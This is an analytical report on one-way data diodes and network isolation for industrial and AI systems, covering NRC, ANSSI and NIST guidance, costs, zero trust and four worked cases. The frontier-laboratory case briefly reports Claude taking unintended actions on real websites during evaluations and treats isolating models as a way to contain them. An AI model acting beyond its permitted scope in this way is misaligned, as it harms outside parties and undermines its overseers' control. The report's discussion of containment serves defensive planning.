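In March 2021 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked the commission to be stricter and make sure, when reviewing reactor designs, that only one-way hardware connects the systems most important to safety with less important ones. It argued that waiting until a plant applied for its operating licence was too late. *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (Sampson, 2021) reports that the NRC team that considered the request found no gap in the rules and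 thought a mandate would reduce flexibility without improving protection. The team also thought that diodes might not suit advanced reactors designed for remote or autonomous operation, which could then need exemptions.

The team's argument is convincing for existing reactors, because those reactors already had the hardware. It is weaker for future reactors, which were the committee's main concern. A designer who relies on two-way links early may find them expensive to remove later.

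The NRC's rule doesn't mandate diodes, but in practice it comes close. An operator has to carry out its approved plan and needs the NRC's permission for any change that would make the plan less effective, so a plant that has committed to a diode can't simply replace it with a firewall.

Sampson's team also recommended an incentive for using one-way links. If a reactor's main safety system can send data to other systems but not receive any, reviewers could leave failures in those other systems out of part of their assessment, which would leave the designer with less to prove.

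The NRC does not consider a diode adequate on its own, because attackers can get around it through suppliers, portable drives, wireless links or physical access. When operators update software behind a diode, the draft guide asks them to check the update for known malware and confirm that nobody altered it in transit. Those checks would probably not have stopped the SolarWinds update, which contained new malware and arrived exactly as the vendor had signed it.

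NRC's draft guide to the newer rule, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), briefly mentions AI, grouping it with remote and autonomous operation as "novel technologies". The draft says an operator that uses them should analyse how an attacker could reach the plant's important functions, then examine the individual systems involved. It also says diodes "may be used" to limit how far a network extends.

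### French and NIST guidance

France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, sorts industrial systems into four classes, with class 4 the most critical. In *La cybersécurité des systèmes industriels* (2025), its advice on links between these systems and an organisation's business network differs by class.

| Class | Outbound to the business network | Inbound from the business network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One-way, enforced by at least a firewall | One-way, with checks on the source, destination and content, and a protocol break |
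| 3 | One-way, enforced by at least a one-way gateway | Same as class 2 |
| 4 | One-way, with an ANSSI-qualified diode as one option | Ruled out |

So a diode is only one of the options, even for class 4. But ANSSI recommends physically separating class 4 systems from lower classes, and strongly advises against relying on software settings for this separation. The guide is not binding unless a regulation makes it so. France also has binding rules for operators of vital infrastructure, issued in eleven sets in 2016 and 2017, according to Help Net Security's *Strong security simplifies compliance for French operators of vital industry*.

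If the turbine controls were in class 4, this advice would rule out sending forecasts to them directly from the business network. The plant could instead run the model on a lower-class industrial system, because ANSSI allows data from such systems to enter class 4 after checks. If the controls were in class 3, they could receive forecasts from the business network after the checks in the table.

NIST treats diodes as optional for industrial networks, but it advises operators to consider making their firewall rules as strict for outbound traffic as for inbound traffic. NIST began revising this guidance in January 2026 (*Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026).

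None of these US, French or NIST documents requires a one-way link specifically for a machine learning system. CISA's guidance on AI in industrial systems recommends one-way transfer but is voluntary. A power plant's obligations therefore depend on what the model is connected to, rather than on whether the plant uses machine learning.

### What isolation costs

The parts for a self-built data diode cost about $70, while some commercial units cost more than $100,000. Story and den Besten cite an industry report that found that diodes were less widely adopted than other security technologies, and suggested that their "reputation for complexity and cost" might be the reason. Security Magazine describes diodes as increasingly common in private companies. Both may be true, since adoption can grow quickly from a low base.

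A cheap diode cannot always replace an expensive one. If a class 4 site follows ANSSI's advice to use a diode, it needs one that the agency has qualified. Free software can also bring legal costs. Story and den Besten warn that lidi, the fastest of the reliable programs they tested, may infringe patents held by Qualcomm. The slower programs UDPcast and pydiode use technology in the public domain.

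Staff time can soon cost more than the hardware. Suppose an isolated site imports 20 items a week, and two people each spend half an hour checking every item. That takes 20 hours a week, or about $83,000 a year at $80 an hour. In less than 15 months, the checks would cost more than a $100,000 diode. An outbound diode sends data out without this work, but staff still have to bring in patches and new models.

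Slow imports also leave models out of date, which matters much more for some uses than others. Suppose a model's detection rate falls by two percentage points for each month since its last update. On average, a model updated monthly would be one point below its best, and a model updated yearly would be 12 points below. If the plant has four turbines and each has a 1% chance of failing in any month, the extra 11-point drop would cause the model to miss one more failure about every 19 years. At a bank facing 1,000 attempted frauds a day, the same drop would cause the model to miss 110 more each day.

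Isolation also makes outside help less effective. An outbound diode lets a security company watch the plant's logs but not disconnect an infected computer. If the site's only link is inbound, the company can't see the logs. A two-way connection would solve both problems but give attackers another route. The NRC's 2026 draft suggests that operators who use a security operations centre may need to analyse whether it creates such a route.

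For remote maintenance, ANSSI suggests opening a connection only on request and for a fixed time, such as four hours. If the plant did this once a month, the connection would be open for 48 hours a year, or about 0.5% of the time. An attacker who has broken into the vendor can wait for the next session, but staff would know when to watch for an attack.

### Physical separation or zero trust?

Many security specialists now favour zero trust, in which a system checks every request, even from a computer on its own network. Traditional defences focus on the edge of the network and often give people broad access once they are inside. NIST points out that a barrier between two zones does not stop an intruder from moving around within one of them. Cloud services and wireless connections also make it harder to tell where an organisation's network ends.

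The history of air gaps supports this argument. Attackers have repeatedly used USB drives to get into isolated networks, which offer little resistance after that if their computers trust one another. Zero trust can also limit what thieves do with stolen credentials, such as Drift's tokens, which a diode can't detect.

The best argument for physical separation is that attackers can compromise access checks that run in software. An attacker who takes over the service that approves requests can approve their own. A data diode enforces one-way transfer in hardware, so an attacker cannot reverse the flow by taking over software.

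Bernstein notes that the US Air Force's Cloud One platform, which intruders reportedly entered through a software flaw, has a zero trust architecture. John Kindervag, who devised the zero trust model and works for the security company Illumio, did not comment directly on the breach, but told Bernstein that zero trust is a strategy rather than a checklist. He said that if a system described as zero trust fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process".

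Kindervag is right that calling a network "zero trust" doesn't prove that an organisation has applied the idea well. But if we blame every breach on the organisation's policy, no breach can count as evidence against zero trust itself. A buyer needs to know how often competent organisations get the policy wrong. Defenders of air gaps make the same mistake if they dismiss every successful USB attack as a failure to follow the rules.

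Zero trust is also hard to apply to old industrial equipment. NIST warns that some controllers don't support the necessary technology and that plant staff may share logins. Checking each request could also delay urgent ones, or block them if part of the system fails. NIST therefore suggests using zero trust for higher-level computers, such as those running site-wide operations and business systems. A diode can protect the controllers below them, which are least able to check requests.

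The turbine system could keep the plant's outbound diode and also have the business network and cloud check every request. The forwarding computer could add readings to cloud storage but not change old ones. A data scientist could train a model but would need a colleague's approval to deploy it, so one stolen login would not be enough to replace the model.

The disagreement is harder to settle for systems that seem to need a two-way link, such as a reactor designed for remote operation. Supporters of separation would redesign the system so that it doesn't need the link, perhaps by putting operators on site, while supporters of zero trust would keep the link and check what crosses it. The choice depends on how valuable the remote connection is and how much damage the worst command sent over it could do.

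### AI that finds software flaws

AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws, which strengthens the case for barriers that don't depend on software. It also makes slow patching more dangerous. Suppose attackers learn of λ usable flaws a year in the software that reads a site's incoming data, and each stays open for *W* years before the site installs a fix. If the discoveries come at random times, the chance that at least one flaw is open at any moment is

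1 − e^(−λ*W*).

With quarterly transfers, a fix takes about seven weeks to arrive on average. At four flaws a year, the site would have an unpatched flaw 42% of the time. If AI raised the number of flaws to 16 a year, the site would have one 88% of the time. To get back to 42%, the delay would have to fall to about 12 days. These figures leave out the time before the vendor has a fix, so the real exposure would be longer.

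If a plant's only link is an outbound diode, attackers cannot exploit flaws in its software over the network, however many they find, because they cannot send anything to that software. An inbound diode does not prevent this.

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. If software makers find and fix flaws faster than attackers find them, firewalls and zero trust systems could become more reliable. Industrial equipment would be among the last to benefit, because operators keep it for a long time. NIST notes that replacing it is sometimes neither affordable nor technically possible in the short or medium term.

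AI may also weaken one advantage of isolation, that attackers get no feedback. Malware carrying a small AI model could examine the computer it reached and choose its next exploit without contacting the attacker. This threat is speculative, but small models already fit on a USB drive, so isolated sites should still monitor their own networks.

### Four cases

Cutting a link is worthwhile in purely financial terms if

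Δ*p* × *L* > *C*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the yearly chance of a successful attack, *L* is the loss from that attack and *C* is the yearly cost of the cut. Nobody can measure Δ*p* precisely, but it is still useful to work out how large it would have to be. The table compares four systems.

| System | What must flow | What the owner can cut | What the cut costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant monitoring | Readings out, occasional updates in | Inbound network traffic | Manual updates and no remote repairs |
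| Hospital inference | Scans in, results to clinicians, occasional updates in | Outbound traffic to the internet and the vendor | On-site hardware and less vendor support |
| Retailer's recommender | Customer activity in, recommendations out almost immediately | Outbound access from training jobs, but neither direction of the live service | Some work preparing software for training |
| Frontier AI laboratory | Code and data in, research results out, answers to customers | Most outbound traffic from models used internally | Slower research and no customers for the isolated models |

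The power plant has the clearest case for a diode. Suppose isolation costs $100,000 a year and a successful attack would cost $50 million. Isolation then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by 0.2 percentage points. Even an expensive diode is cheap compared with an outage, since a 100-megawatt turbine selling electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour earns $120,000 a day. A small water company with much less revenue might reasonably look for a cheaper product.

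**A hospital** needs to protect patient records, so outbound traffic is the main concern. A full air gap would be impractical for a model that reads 300 scans a day, because carrying them across by hand, at two minutes each, would take 10 hours. The hospital can run the model on site and receive updates through an inbound diode. But if the results go to ordinary hospital computers with internet access, malware could send patient data out along with them. A guard that passes only a patient number and a short, fixed-format result would reduce this leak. Showing results on a separate screen next to the scanner would be safer but less convenient. Doctors need to be able to read the scans without the model, since a vendor that can't connect remotely may take longer to fix a fault.

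A retailer would gain little from isolating its recommender. The service has to receive customers' clicks and send recommendations back, so a diode in either direction would break it. The retailer could replace live recommendations with a fixed list updated weekly. If this cost $5 million a year in lost sales and the worst likely attack would cost $20 million, the change would have to lower the yearly chance of that attack by 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. The retailer would do better to check every request, limit each account's permissions and block training jobs from reaching the internet.

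**A frontier laboratory** may need isolation both to protect its models from thieves and to protect other people from its models. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Tests without real websites are safer for outsiders but may be less realistic for an agent that will later use the internet.

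A laboratory can protect its most valuable weights by keeping them behind a link that strictly limits outbound data. This protects them much less if the laboratory also serves customers from a copy in an ordinary data centre, because a thief would target that copy. The laboratory therefore has to choose which models to isolate based on how much sales revenue it can give up.
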